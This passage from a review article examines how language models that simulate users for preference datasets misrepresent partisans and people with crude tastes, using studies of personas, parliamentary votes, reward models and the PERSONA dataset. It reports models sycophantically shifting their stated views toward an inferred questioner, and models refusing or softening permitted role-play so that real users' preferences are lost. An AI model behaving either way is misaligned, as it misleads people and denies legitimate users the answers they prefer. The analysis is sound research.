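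Since the same model voted at every level of detail, the drift must come from what the persona-writing model added. That model may have made too many personas explicitly Democrats, and may also have written others that the voting model treated as Democrats. The longer descriptions were more cheerful. They often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. Personas with more model-written detail also drifted on questions with no party label. They were more likely to choose an expensive green car over a cheaper one, a humanities degree over a scientific one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to these questions, so they could show that the personas' tastes moved but not that they moved away from the public's.

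Using a different model to cast the votes did not remove the drift, and neither did prompts that encouraged neutrality. One exception was the chat version of Yi-34B, which leaned strongly to the right when it simulated the 2020 election. The researchers did not test base models, so the drift could come from safety training, some other part of post-training, or the pretraining data.

A developer who asks a model to write biographies for 58-year-old men from Texas may therefore get too few men like Ray, even if the model then plays each persona perfectly. The obvious precaution is to set each persona's party and main opinions from survey data before the model writes anything else. The model might still make Ray more cheerful than most people who share his views.

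### Playing American partisans

A model may play one party's supporters less accurately than the other's, even when the developer supplies the right personas. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) had five base models answer three published surveys as Democrats and Republicans. In the first, partisans rated both parties on qualities such as morality and intelligence. In the second, they judged whether each party's supporters would subvert democracy to help their side. In the third, they said how they thought the other party saw them.

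The researchers compared the simulated answers with the real ones using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one set into the other. They tested five models and described the personas in five ways, from short lists of demographic facts to long life stories (which base models also wrote), giving 25 comparisons per survey. A count of their published results shows that simulated Republicans fit the human data worse than simulated Democrats in 21 of 25 comparisons on the first survey, 12 on the second and 21 on the third.

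Safety training cannot explain this gap, because base models have had none. Kang and colleagues also tested one post-trained model, GPT-4o, and its simulated Republicans fit better than its simulated Democrats on two of the three surveys. They used a different procedure for GPT-4o, which first wrote expert-style notes on each persona and then reasoned before answering. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of post-training, but it also does not support the idea that post-training makes Republicans harder to simulate.

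The base models also understated partisan hostility. Among real people, Democrats and Republicans differed by about 1.6 points in how they rated the same party. Every base model produced a smaller gap with every type of description, and the gap was between 0.7 and 1.3 points with the longest life stories. GPT-4o came closer to the human gap than any of them, although its answers were too similar to each other and seldom extreme. A developer who saw only a base model's results would find the simulated partisans too polite about each other and might wrongly blame safety training.

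A large distance can mean that a simulated Republican is too mild, too fierce or mistaken in some other way. Poor personas may also account for part of the distance. In a test with one model on the third survey, removing life stories that contradicted themselves or went off topic cut the distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

### Voting in the European Parliament

Simulations of politicians are easier to check than simulations of ordinary voters because politicians' votes are public. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had four post-trained models play 710 members of the Parliament in 47 important votes from 2024. Each prompt gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group, followed by speeches from the debate with names and parties removed. The model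 then voted for or against, or abstained.

The researchers scored the predictions with a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for finding each type of vote without predicting it too often. These are the scores for the best setup, which used Llama 3.1 70B, next to the scores from simply predicting "for" every time:

| Group, roughly from left to right | Llama 3.1 70B | Always "for" | Gain |
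|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.711 | 0.521 | 0.190 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.924 | 0.909 | 0.015 |
| Greens | 0.867 | 0.768 | 0.099 |
| Renew (liberals) | 0.900 | 0.901 | −0.001 |
| European People's Party (center-right) | 0.804 | 0.762 | 0.042 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 0.592 | 0.283 | 0.309 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.529 | 0.135 | 0.394 |

Llama clearly used what it knew about right-wing politicians, even though it still made many mistakes about them. Compared with a rule that uses no information about anyone, it gained the most on the two groups furthest to the right and nothing on the liberals. The first column of scores suggests that Llama plays right-wing politicians badly, but those scores don't account for how easy the centrist groups are to predict. About 77% of all the votes were "for", and the centrist groups voted that way so often that the rule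 does very well on them.

Some of those mistakes softened a group's positions and others exaggerated them. Llama predicted that the Conservatives and Reformists would back rules on greener product design and the energy performance of buildings, which they opposed. It made the opposite error for Identity and Democracy, predicting opposition to laws on ozone-depleting substances and on consumer information for the green transition, which the group supported. Identity and Democracy also abstained as a group more often than any other, and Llama almost never predicted an abstention. Llama also wrongly predicted that the far left would support measures on Ukraine and on digital data.

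Kreutner and colleagues then had a model rewrite the speeches to argue the opposite position. Simulated centrists mostly kept their votes, while simulated members of the far-left and right-wing groups changed theirs more often. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, on a typical proposal, 14.9% of Identity and Democracy's votes switched from "for" to "against" and 14.3% switched the other way. For The Left the figures were 6.1% and zero, and for the Socialists both were zero.

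The researchers take this as a sign that models struggle to hold positions that differ from their own. Without a persona, the two larger models voted for all but four of the 47 proposals, much as the centrist groups did. But nobody knows how the real members would have voted after hearing the opposite speeches. A member might well have changed sides if their group's spokesperson had argued the other way. The rewritten speeches also differed in style and length, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have affected the votes.

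Politicians are also an easy test of a simulator because party membership reveals so much about them, whereas an ordinary voter like Ray has no party whip or voting record. The smaller Llama scored 0.681 when given the member's name, 0.722 when also given the national party, and 0.728 when given every detail.

### Scoring the answers

A developer who has simulated Ray faithfully may still lose his preferences if the reward model favors other people's. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined seven open reward models, most of them released in 2023. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle turned the scores into shares with the formula

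share of answer a = exp(r_a) / (sum of exp(r) over all the answers)

and compared these shares with the real answers of 60 demographic groups.

The reward models most closely matched people in the American South with little formal education, so they did not simply favor the left. They were a poor match for people with more extreme ideologies and for some religious groups. The formula may explain part of this, because when a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, the shares come out nearly even, as they would in a group whose members disagree. People at each end of the political spectrum tend to agree more among themselves, so a reward model could match them poorly whichever way it leans.

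Elle also tested whether describing the user would change the scores, which matters more for personalization. Adding a party, an ideology or another trait to the prompt had very little effect, and most of the models matched a group better without the description. Telling one of these reward models that Ray is a conservative Republican would therefore do little to make it score answers as he would. But developers trained these models to give one score for everybody. A personalized preference model trained on choices from many known users might respond better.

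Earlier work did find that models lean left. Fulay and colleagues reported in 2024 that training models to be more truthful on factual questions made them lean further left. Hagendorff (2025) suggests in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that this happens because accepting the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate and public health matches the liberal position. This leftward shift is compatible with Elle's result, since a model can move left in training without ending up closest to left-wing people.

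### Whether harmlessness requires a left lean

Hagendorff goes further and argues that a harmless and honest model must lean left. In this account, developers train models to avoid harm and treat people fairly, which are central to progressive morality, but their guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. Honesty pushes a model toward expert opinion, which people on the far right reject more often on climate change and vaccines. Hagendorff also cites research linking left-wing governments to lower military spending, less inequality and better public health, and linking liberals to openness and reflective thinking. On this view, researchers who call the lean a bias are arguing against harmlessness and honesty.

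These premises are too weak to support the conclusion. A model can't infer whether to favor a gun law from a finding that liberals are more open on average. Treating lower military spending as a reduction in harm assumes that armies don't prevent wars, which is part of what left and right disagree about. An opponent of abortion also believes she is preventing harm of the gravest kind. A rule against harm therefore favors a side only after someone has decided what counts as harm. Honesty can determine what a model says about whether the climate is warming, but not how much tax it says a family should pay.

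Developers chose to leave loyalty and authority out of the guidelines, and they could change that. Hagendorff mentions that Meta and xAI are already trying to reduce the left lean of their models. The right-leaning Yi-34B is also hard to explain if training a model to be harmless and honest necessarily makes it lean left, unless Yi-34B's training in these traits was unusually weak.

A more modest version of the argument is plausible. Harmlessness rules, as developers now write them, may cover more subjects on which right-wing users hold strong views. Ray's opinions on immigration come closer to breaking a rule against hate speech than Nina's opinions on police budgets do. A rule against violence would apply to a left-wing user who wanted to smash landlords' windows, but Nina doesn't want to do that. If safety training works this way, it should soften Ray's views on immigration and leave his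 views on income tax unchanged.

Even the full argument covers only a model's own opinions, not role-play. A model that honestly predicts Ray's choice will have him pick the answer favoring lower immigration, so honesty training should work against softening his views in such predictions.

### Answering a conservative questioner

A recent audit shows that safety-trained models readily give conservative answers to some people. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, for their own views on 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. They ran the tests in April 2026, and in some runs the questioner first claimed to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican.

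| Questioner | Questions on which the model answered more like Democrats |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative description moved the models by 28 to 62 percentage points, and the progressive one by 10 to 17. Törnberg and Schimmel calculate, using the average distance from each party's answers, that the models moved eight times as far to the right as to the left.

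That ratio exaggerates the difference because the models started on the left, at 70 to 77%, with 23 to 30 points left to rise but 70 to 77 points to fall. The progressive description produced between a third and three-quarters of the largest possible shift, and the conservative one between about 40% and 80%. The models that leaned furthest left at the start also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80, though from only six models), and Törnberg and Schimmel agree that a ceiling effect would produce this pattern. When they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic one 75% of the time for a questioner with no description and 87% for a progressive. The models may therefore have already been treating an unknown questioner much like a progressive.

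With or without the ratio, the audit is evidence against the strong claim that safety training taught these models to avoid conservative opinions. If it had, they should have kept avoiding them when a conservative asked, but all six gave answers closer to those of Republicans on most of the questions. However, these were ordinary survey questions, and the result may not extend to views that safety rules restrict more directly.

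Agreeing with a questioner is a different task from simulating one. A model that training has rewarded for agreeing with people can give Ray the standard Republican answer every time, but to simulate him it has to know where he disagrees with his party, perhaps on raising the minimum wage. The audit also checked only which party's answers the model's were closer to, so an answer could count as Republican and still be much milder than Ray's. And the models replied with a single letter, so the audit is weak evidence of whether they could write his messages.

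The two tasks may overlap somewhat. Törnberg and Schimmel think the description probably worked partly as an instruction to give conservative answers, which is close to asking the model to play a role. The tasks also overlap when a simulated user talks to a chatbot. If the chatbot is told that Ray is a conservative and offers him two answers that both lean right, his choice between them reveals little about his politics.

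### Four explanations compared

Safety training is one of at least four reasons a model might play Ray worse than Nina. Each would produce a different pattern of errors.

| Explanation | Would base models show it? | Whom it affects most | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | No | Users whose views come close to a rule | Refusal or softening on particular subjects |
| The model's default lean carries over into the role | Probably less | Users far from the default on either side | A shift toward the model's usual answer on any subject |
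| The training text contains little by the group itself | Yes | Groups that write less online | The group as outsiders describe it |
| The model knows little about the group's positions | Yes | Small or unfamiliar groups | Scattered mistakes, fewer with a fuller persona |

The default lean best fits the results of the simulated elections. The personas drifted toward the Democrats, but also toward green cars and *La La Land*, and safety rules don't cover taste in films. The default lean also fits the errors about the European far left, because a model trained mainly to avoid right-wing opinions should have played the far left well. Post-training may still cause much of the lean. Kreutner and colleagues cite two studies in which models tuned on human feedback leaned further left than base models. Post-training could therefore soften Ray's views even if no rule had ever penalized them.

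The gap that Kang and colleagues found in base models must have one of the two explanations that apply before post-training, but their results don't show which. None of their tests varied the amount of text by Republicans in a model's training data, or measured its knowledge of Republicans separately from how it simulated them. They do cite research by Wang and colleagues, who found that models given a demographic label tend to answer as outsiders imagine the group would. That kind of error would often exaggerate Ray into a caricature rather than soften him. Llama seems to have made the same kind of error when it wrongly had Identity and Democracy vote against environmental laws, since an outsider would expect the far right to oppose them.

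There is less evidence that safety training itself has an effect. Lyman and colleagues found that the clearest partisan effect of post-training was to reduce the extra harshness toward Republicans. This could make a simulated Democrat less harsh about Republicans, so it doesn't clearly favor the left.

A developer could separate most of these explanations with matched personas. Ray and Nina should be equally firm and equally far from average opinion, and each should face some questions close to a safety rule and some far from one. The developer would run both personas on the base and post-trained versions of one model, have each version speak, choose and predict for them, and compare the results with real left-wing and right-wing voters. If Ray became milder only after post-training, and only on immigration, that would point to safety training. If he also became milder about income tax and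 started to prefer musicals, the model's default lean would be the likelier cause. If the base version made the same mistakes, changing the safety training would not correct them.

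## How refusal and softening bias a preference dataset

The effect of refusals on a dataset depends on whether the developer drops them, retries them, or counts them as a choice. Softened choices usually enter the dataset unnoticed. PERSONA, one of the first large datasets of simulated preferences, is a useful example because one model produced most of it and the researchers published the main prompts.

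### How GPT-4 built PERSONA

Castricato and colleagues released PERSONA in 2024 with 1,586 personas, 3,868 prompts and 317,200 preference pairs, or 200 pairs per persona. The personas start from US Census Bureau records of individual survey respondents, and the prompts come from PRISM. OpenAI's GPT-4 acted at six points:

| Step | What GPT-4 did | What could happen to a user like Frank |
|---|---|---|
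| Filtering personas | Flagged contradictory profiles, about 8.5% of them | An unusual but real mix of traits looks like a contradiction |
| Completing personas | Wrote open-ended details, such as lifestyle | He gets a harmless hobby instead of a taste for dirty jokes |
| Choosing prompts | Screened out questions it judged uncontroversial | Questions about taste disappear |
| Writing a first answer | Answered without seeing the persona | The answer is clean |
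| Rewriting the answer | Criticized it from the persona's point of view and revised it | GPT-4 refuses, or makes the answer only slightly cheeky |
| Judging | Picked the answer the persona would prefer | GPT-4 applies the same mild idea of Frank |

The last column lists risks, not errors that the researchers found.

PERSONA would have been unlikely to include Frank's tastes. Before GPT-4 screened the prompts, the researchers removed every one that lacked a question mark, a rule that excludes "Tell me the dirtiest joke you know." They kept fewer than half of PRISM's 8,011 prompts. The 33 attributes that make up a persona include no sense of humor, prejudice or liking for risk, so a persona could include such a taste only under a broad field such as lifestyle or "defining quirks". The two complete profiles in the appendix describe a 73-year-old who enjoys gardening and a ten-year-old who believes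 in fairness and kindness.

The simulated users also chose between answers less often than the number of pairs suggests. GPT-4 wrote a generic answer and then rewrote it for the persona, and the researchers recorded the rewrite as the preferred answer. Frank's pair might therefore be a clean joke and a cheeky one. He would prefer the cheeky joke, as recorded, but he would have liked a filthy one even more, and the dataset doesn't include one. A reward model would have to extrapolate how far beyond cheeky his taste goes.

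The prompts in the appendix make this more likely. They instructed GPT-4 to be "subtle and indirect" and not to mention the persona's attributes. That makes sense for a chatbot that shouldn't reveal a user's attributes, but it works against users with blunt tastes. The prompts also stated that every persona prefers short answers and required the rewrite to be shorter than the original. Since the rewrite is the preferred answer in every pair, a reward model could score well on PERSONA by favoring shorter answers, without learning much about the personas.

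Castricato and colleagues do not mention refusals in the paper or its appendix, so it is unclear how often GPT-4 declined to rewrite an answer or how their software handled those cases. If their software did not filter out refusals, it would have recorded a reply such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" as the answer Frank preferred.

### What PERSONA's checks can detect

To test the assumption that personas prefer the rewritten answers, the researchers had GPT-4 play the personas and choose. It picked the rewritten answer 96% of the time. But GPT-4 had also written both answers, so if its idea of Frank was too mild, it would approve a rewrite based on that same idea. It may also have preferred the rewrites because they were shorter or better edited. A simple control would be to have GPT-4 play Frank and choose between the original answer and one rewritten for his prim sister. If it also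 picked the sister's version 96% of the time, the first result would have little to do with Frank's persona.

The 96% is also an average over all kinds of users. A 4% error rate could mean GPT-4 rejected a few rewrites for every persona, or rejected every rewrite for about 63 of the 1,586 personas and none for the rest. A developer who cares about unusual users needs the figure for each persona.

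Castricato and colleagues also compared models with people. They gave 20 personas to 80 paid participants, four to a persona, and each participant answered ten questions by choosing the answer the persona would prefer. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

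If two judges agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.70. GPT-4's kappa with the human raters was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, which counts as substantial agreement.

The human raters were also imitating the personas. They were told to set aside their own preferences and answer as they thought the persona would, and nobody checked whether they shared the persona's views. High agreement therefore shows that GPT-4 and the raters had similar ideas of these people, but not that either was right about them. The comparison can still help detect softening, because human raters have had no safety training. If GPT-4 had badly softened one of the 20 personas, its choices could have differed from theirs. But a sample of 20 can easily miss the difficult cases. If one persona in 50 had an openly disfavored taste, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about two-thirds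 of the time.

The researchers acknowledge that simulated feedback may not match real preferences and that models may play some groups less well, especially underrepresented or marginalized ones. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its mistakes matter less than the design. A developer who replaced it with a current model but kept the same checks would still not learn whether the new model refuses to play Frank or softens the part.

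### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 users each choose between a crude answer and a clean one, and 300 of them prefer the crude answer. A developer simulates all 1,000 with a model. The model plays the 700 who prefer the clean answer perfectly but refuses to play 120 (40%) of the other 300, and the developer drops those 120. That leaves 180 crude choices out of 880, or 20.5%. If the model also softens a quarter of the remaining 180, so that 45 of them pick the clean answer, the dataset has 135 crude choices out of 880, or 15.3%, about half the true share of 30%.

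Some software records a clean choice whenever it can't find a valid answer, and a developer may also treat a refusal to choose the crude answer as a rejection of it. If refusals count as clean choices, the crude share falls to 135 out of 1,000, or 13.5%.

A reward model that gives everyone the same score turns these shares into a gap between the two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap that best fits the data is the natural logarithm of the clean choices divided by the crude ones:

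| Dataset | Crude choices | Clean choices | Crude share | Reward gap in favor of clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 300 | 700 | 30% | 0.85 |
| Refusals dropped | 180 | 700 | 20.5% | 1.36 |
| Refusals dropped, a quarter of the rest softened | 135 | 745 | 15.3% | 1.71 |
| Refusals counted as clean, a quarter of the rest softened | 135 | 865 | 13.5% | 1.86 |

The clean answer wins in every row, so a chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring answer would behave the same with all four datasets. The size of the gap matters more in ordinary training, where developers usually limit how far a chatbot can move from its starting behavior. Under the standard form of this limit, optimal training multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving the clean answer by exp(gap / β), where a smaller β means a looser limit. With a β of 0.5, a chatbot that started out giving each answer half the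 time would still give the crude answer 15.5% of the time after training on the real users' data, but only 3.2% of the time after training on the dataset with a gap of 1.71.

The same errors can also reverse a majority. If p is the true share of users who prefer the crude answer, f the share of them whom the model refuses to play, and s the share of the remainder whom it softens, then the share in the data after dropping refusals is

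p(1 − f)(1 − s) / (1 − pf)

With f at 40% and s at 25%, a crude answer that 60% of users prefer gets only 35.5% of the recorded choices. At these error rates, any crude answer that fewer than about 77% of users prefer will look less popular than the alternative. Gory films and dirty jokes have large audiences, so such cases may not be rare.

A refusal rate of 40% is high. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues measured about that rate in one model when it could answer freely, and far lower rates in most others. If the refusal rate were 5% and the softening stayed the same, the crude share in the example would be 21.7%. Most of the bias would remain, although the developer would lose only 15 of 1,000 users.

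### Refusals as missing answers

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that training on human preferences combines survey research with content moderation, because it collects, filters and aggregates people's judgments and uses the result to determine what a chatbot may produce. They focus on how developers select and instruct raters, and find that current practice falls short of survey standards, including in how developers define the population and combine its answers. They also find that developers' rules about acceptable output are embedded so deeply in these systems that outsiders have trouble examining them.

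Their subject is human raters, but the two roles conflict more directly in a simulated user. A survey researcher would see the 120 refusals in the example as missing answers that make the survey less accurate, while a content moderator might see them as the model working as its developer intended. A company may have good reasons to keep its chatbot from telling crude jokes, but those reasons don't change how many people like such jokes. If the model applies the company's rule when it is supposed to report preferences, the dataset can't show how many users the rule affects.

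Survey researchers have well-tested methods for handling missing answers, but few AI researchers are trained in data collection, as Eckman, Plank and Kreuter point out in *Position*. Whether a method works depends on why the answers are missing. Suppose a server failure deletes 40% of the 1,000 answers at random. The sample is smaller, but the crude share should stay near 30%. If a model's refusals depend only on something in the persona, such as the phrase "loves vulgar jokes", the developer can use answers from other users with that phrase in place of the missing ones. If the refusals depend on something the persona doesn't record, such as how vulgar the user likes his jokes, the users who answered differ from those who refused in a way the developer can't see.

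A developer has the full persona of every user the model refused to play, which is an advantage over a pollster, who knows little about the people who hang up.

### What weighting can repair

The usual correction is to give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. Eckman (2025) describes how to do this for training data. The developer collects the characteristics of the people who label the data, calculates weights that match them to the population, and copies their answers into the dataset in proportion to those weights. In the example, 180 of the 300 users with crude tastes answered, so each answer from that group should count 300/180, or 1.67, times. The developer could do this by including each of their answers five times and everyone else's three times.

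This weighting corrects for the refusals but not for the softening. The 135 crude choices now count as 225, but the 45 softened ones also count for more, as 75 clean choices. The crude share rises to 22.5%, still well short of 30%. In the formula, weighting cancels f and leaves p(1 − s), because it corrects only for missing records, and softened choices are still recorded.

If the developer knew that the model had softened exactly a quarter of these users, dividing 22.5% by 0.75 would give the correct 30%. The developer can't get that fraction from the simulated data and would need real people's choices to estimate it. Even then, the correction would fix only the total. It wouldn't identify which users had false records, which the developer would need to know to personalize a model.

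Weighting does worse when a model refuses the strongest tastes most often. Suppose there is no softening, and that 100 of the 300 users who like crude humor want filthy jokes while the other 200 want cheeky ones. The model refuses to simulate 90 of the first group and 30 of the second, which is still 120 refusals. The developer then asks the group to choose between a filthy joke and a cheeky one. A third of the real 300 would pick the filthy joke, but only 10 of the 180 simulated users who answer (5.6%) pick it. Multiplying every answer by 1.67 brings the group back to 300 but leaves that share at 5.6%.

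If the personas record which kind of joke each user likes, the developer can weight the two groups separately. The 10 remaining fans of filthy jokes would count 10 times each and the 170 others about 1.18 times. This restores the fans' share to a third, but the result then depends heavily on 10 users. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size by dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Here, the 180 answers are only about as informative as 73 equally weighted ones. If the model had refused to play any of the 100 fans, there would be no answers from that group to weight.

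### Why more personas do not help

Adding personas reduces only random error. With 880 answers, the margin of error around the 15.3% is about 2.4 percentage points either way. With 88,000, it would be about a quarter of a point, but the estimate would still be biased.

Adding only personas with crude tastes works better, but only as well as weighting. To get 300 answers from a group that the model refuses to simulate 40% of the time, the developer needs 500 personas. A quarter of those 300 answers would still be softened, leaving 225 that aren't, which again gives 22.5%.

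Adding personas does not necessarily add new preferences either. *PersonalLLM*, a benchmark for adapting chatbots to individual users, reports that models prompted with broad traits such as race have more uniform preferences than people do. A developer who writes a hundred more men like Frank, with different jobs and hometowns, may therefore get a hundred similar sets of choices. *PersonalLLM* gets more variety by building its simulated users from a set of existing reward models. But if every one of those reward models scores the clean joke above the dirty one, any weighted average of their scores will too, and no user built this way will prefer the dirty joke as Frank does.

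### What a personalized model learns about these users

A personalized preference model has this problem too, even though it doesn't have to average Frank with everyone else. Its errors fall entirely on people like him. Suppose a chatbot gives each of the 1,000 users whichever answer their simulated record favors, and gives a clean answer to the 120 who have no record. It satisfies all 700 users who prefer clean answers but only 135 of the 300 who don't. Its success rate is 83.5% overall but 45% for users with crude tastes. It would still score 100% if it were tested against the simulated choices.

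The harm from softening depends on whether it is occasional or consistent. If the model softens a random quarter of Frank's choices, the personalized model learns that he picks the dirty joke 75% of the time. It would still usually predict his favorite correctly, but with too little confidence. If the model instead softens every choice for the same quarter of users, the personalized model learns that these users like clean jokes, and more records of the same kind would make it more certain of this error. Softening might also affect only the filthiest jokes. The personalized model would then learn that Frank enjoys a cheeky joke but dislikes a filthy one, which is plausible but wrong.

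Personalized models also apply what they learn from one user to others. When the real Frank starts using the chatbot, the model has seen few of his choices, so it relies partly on how common his taste was in training. Suppose a user's choice misrepresents his taste one time in ten, and Frank has just picked a dirty joke. If 30% of users in the training data liked crude answers, the chance that he is one of them is 79%. If only 15.3% did, the chance is 62%. A model trained on the biased data will therefore need more evidence from Frank before it acts on his taste than one trained on accurate data.

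A reward model can add its own errors, which correcting the dataset would not remove. For example, Elle found a poor fit to people with extreme ideologies.

### Checks for a dataset builder

A developer can find much of this bias before training. The easiest check is to log every refusal with the persona, the prompt, both answers and the step at which it happened. Many systems ask again when a model doesn't return a usable answer, so the log should include failed attempts. If the model refuses to play Frank four times and then picks the clean joke, the final dataset will contain only an ordinary choice. In a design like PERSONA's, the log should also cover the rewriting step, since a refusal there could enter the data as a persona's preferred answer. The developer should then calculate refusal rates for each persona and kind of prompt. In the worked example, the rate is 12% over all 1,000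 users but 40% among those with crude tastes.

To detect softening, the developer needs choices from people who hold the view or have the taste. PERSONA's human check used different recruits and instructions. Zhang and colleagues gave suitable instructions when they collected a preference dataset from 3,603 people, whom they asked to go by their own opinion and not an outside standard. A developer could recruit people who like crude humor, have them choose between the same pairs as the simulated users, and simulate each of them from a persona. The softening rate is the share of people who chose the crude answer but whose simulated versions chose the clean one.

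This doesn't take many people if the developer only wants to correct the total. In the example, a sample of 100 people who chose the crude answer would give a softening rate of about 25%, with a margin of error of 8.5 points. Applying that range to the weighted share of 22.5% puts the true share between about 27% and 34%. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human choice, the choices could cost little more than $100, though finding the right people would add to that. Most developers want to cover many tastes and kinds of prompt, and would need a separate sample for each.

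Human answers are not a perfect standard either. Someone who enjoys cruel jokes may not admit it to a researcher. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that interface design and rater training can systematically change the preferences people express, even when the underlying reward stays the same. The developer should therefore give people and simulated users the same wording and layout, and let people answer anonymously. If people still hide their crudest preferences, the comparison will underestimate how much the model softens them.

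The third check uses matched pairs and needs no human sample. The developer writes two versions of Frank that are identical except that one loves vulgar jokes and the other loves puns. The first chooses between a vulgar joke and a plain one, and the second between a pun and a plain one. If the model follows the taste for puns 95% of the time and the taste for vulgarity 70% of the time, it has a problem with vulgarity in particular. If both figures are 70%, it is probably bad at using personas in general. The jokes in each pair should be about equally long, and the developer should run each pair in both orders, because *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice* (Zhao, 2026) lists length and position among the biases to look for in preference data.

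PERSONA already includes most of what this kind of test needs. Castricato and colleagues added one attribute to each persona in sets of 40 short personas and measured how well the choices before and after the addition agreed. They found that no single attribute dominated the choices. But their 20 questions covered mixed subjects, and a love of vulgar jokes should matter a great deal for a request for a joke and hardly at all for a question about taxes. A developer could repeat the test using only requests where the added taste should decide the answer. High agreement would then suggest that the model was ignoring the taste.

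The matched test can miss softening that affects both versions of Frank, and it can't show how often a real fan of vulgar jokes would choose a plain one. It works best for deciding where to spend money on human comparisons. D'Alonzo and colleagues found that developers disclose too little about preference training for outsiders to judge how well it represents different people. Someone releasing a simulated dataset could avoid this problem by including the refusal log and the unweighted choices, so other researchers could see which users were missing and try different corrections.

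## Base models as simulated users

If post-training makes models refuse to play Frank or play a milder version of him, a developer could simulate him with a base model, which has had no post-training. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach and offer a method in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*.

### The argument

A base model learned to write from text by hundreds of millions of people, some of them crude, reckless or bigoted, so it should be able to write like any of them. Nobody trained it to refuse or penalized it for rudeness. It also learned to produce each kind of text about as often as it occurs in the training data. If all this is true, a base model given a suitable description of Frank should express his tastes about as often as men like him do.

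Moon and colleagues write that post-training pushes a model toward a single helpful, unemotional voice. When they asked post-trained models for life stories, the models gave short, vague and evasive ones. When these models played a person with a given life story, they chose only positive and helpful actions.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that text represents the people being simulated. Fans of filthy jokes may write about them online far out of proportion to their share of the population, and people who write about politics may be angrier than people who only vote. Lyman and colleagues' base models described the parties more harshly than real Americans did, as one would expect if the angriest people write the most. The developer also needs a prompt that makes the model continue as Frank rather than as another writer.

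### Getting a base model to play someone

A base model has not learned to follow instructions, so telling it to be Frank may not work. Instead, the developer writes the start of a document that Frank's words would continue. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used an interview transcript. The interviewer asks about the participant's politics, the participant says "I am a Democrat," and the interviewer then asks a survey question. The text stops where the answer should begin, and the model continues it.

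Moon and colleagues' method, Anthology, uses a first-person life story, or backstory, instead of a short description. It has four steps:

1. A base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, writes life stories in response to an open request such as "Tell me about yourself." The published collection has about 10,000.
2. Language models work out who each narrator is. If the story states an age, income or education, GPT-4o extracts it. Otherwise, a model answers each demographic question 40 times as the narrator, which gives a probability for each possible answer.
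3. The researchers match each real survey respondent to a story.
4. The model reads the story and the respondent's demographic details, then answers the survey.

In one of the stories, a narrator in their sixties remembers going to school hungry. Their mother bought roses when the narrator would rather have had bread and milk. A story like this suggests a temperament and a way of talking that a list of demographic facts leaves out.

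To match people with stories, the researchers multiply the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's traits:

weight = P(same age group) × P(same income group) × P(same education) × …

Suppose a narrator has an 80% chance of being in Frank's age group, a 95% chance of being a man and a 50% chance of having Frank's level of education. On these three traits, the weight is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.38. In the version that usually worked best, each respondent gets the story with the highest weight, even if another respondent gets the same one. The weights don't account for tastes, so Frank could be matched with the story of a man his age who hates vulgar jokes. A developer could fix this by adding a question about humor to the second step.

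Moon and colleagues compared simulated answers with real ones from a Pew Research Center survey on biomedical and food issues. Like Kang and colleagues, they measured error as Wasserstein distance, where a lower distance means a closer match.

| What the model was given | Llama 3 70B, base | Llama 3 70B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| A short biography | 0.254 | 0.462 |
| A list of questions and answers about the person | 0.238 | 0.422 |
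| A matched life story | 0.227 | 0.413 |

Even the best simulation was far from perfect, since two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.057. The choice between the base and post-trained versions mattered much more than the life story. When the researchers assigned stories at random, the base model's error was 0.270, worse than with a short biography. With another base model, Mixtral 8x22B, life stories beat the short biography on this survey but did worse on two others. The base version of Llama 3 8B had an error of 0.416 with matched stories, about the same as the post-trained 70B model, so a lack of post-training was not enough to make a simulation accurate.

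Errors also grew with age, from 0.200 for people under 50 to 0.242 for those aged 50 to 64 and 0.303 for those 65 and over. Older people may have written less of these models' training text.

More recent work uses longer stories. *Anamnesis* (2026), a software platform built on Anthology, draws on stories that base models wrote by answering a series of questions from the American Voices Project, an interview study. Kang and colleagues gave their simulated partisans long stories of this kind.

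### Emulation and estimation

Post-trained models do better at estimating a group's answers than at emulating its members. Grief-Albert and colleagues think earlier studies disagreed about language models as survey respondents because they mixed up these two tasks. In emulation, a model answers as individual members of the group, and many samples together form the group's distribution. In estimation, the model directly gives the share of the group that would choose each answer. To emulate men like Frank, a model might choose between two jokes 100 times as such a man, and the developer would count the choices. To estimate their preferences, it would give a single figure, such as 85% for the dirty joke.

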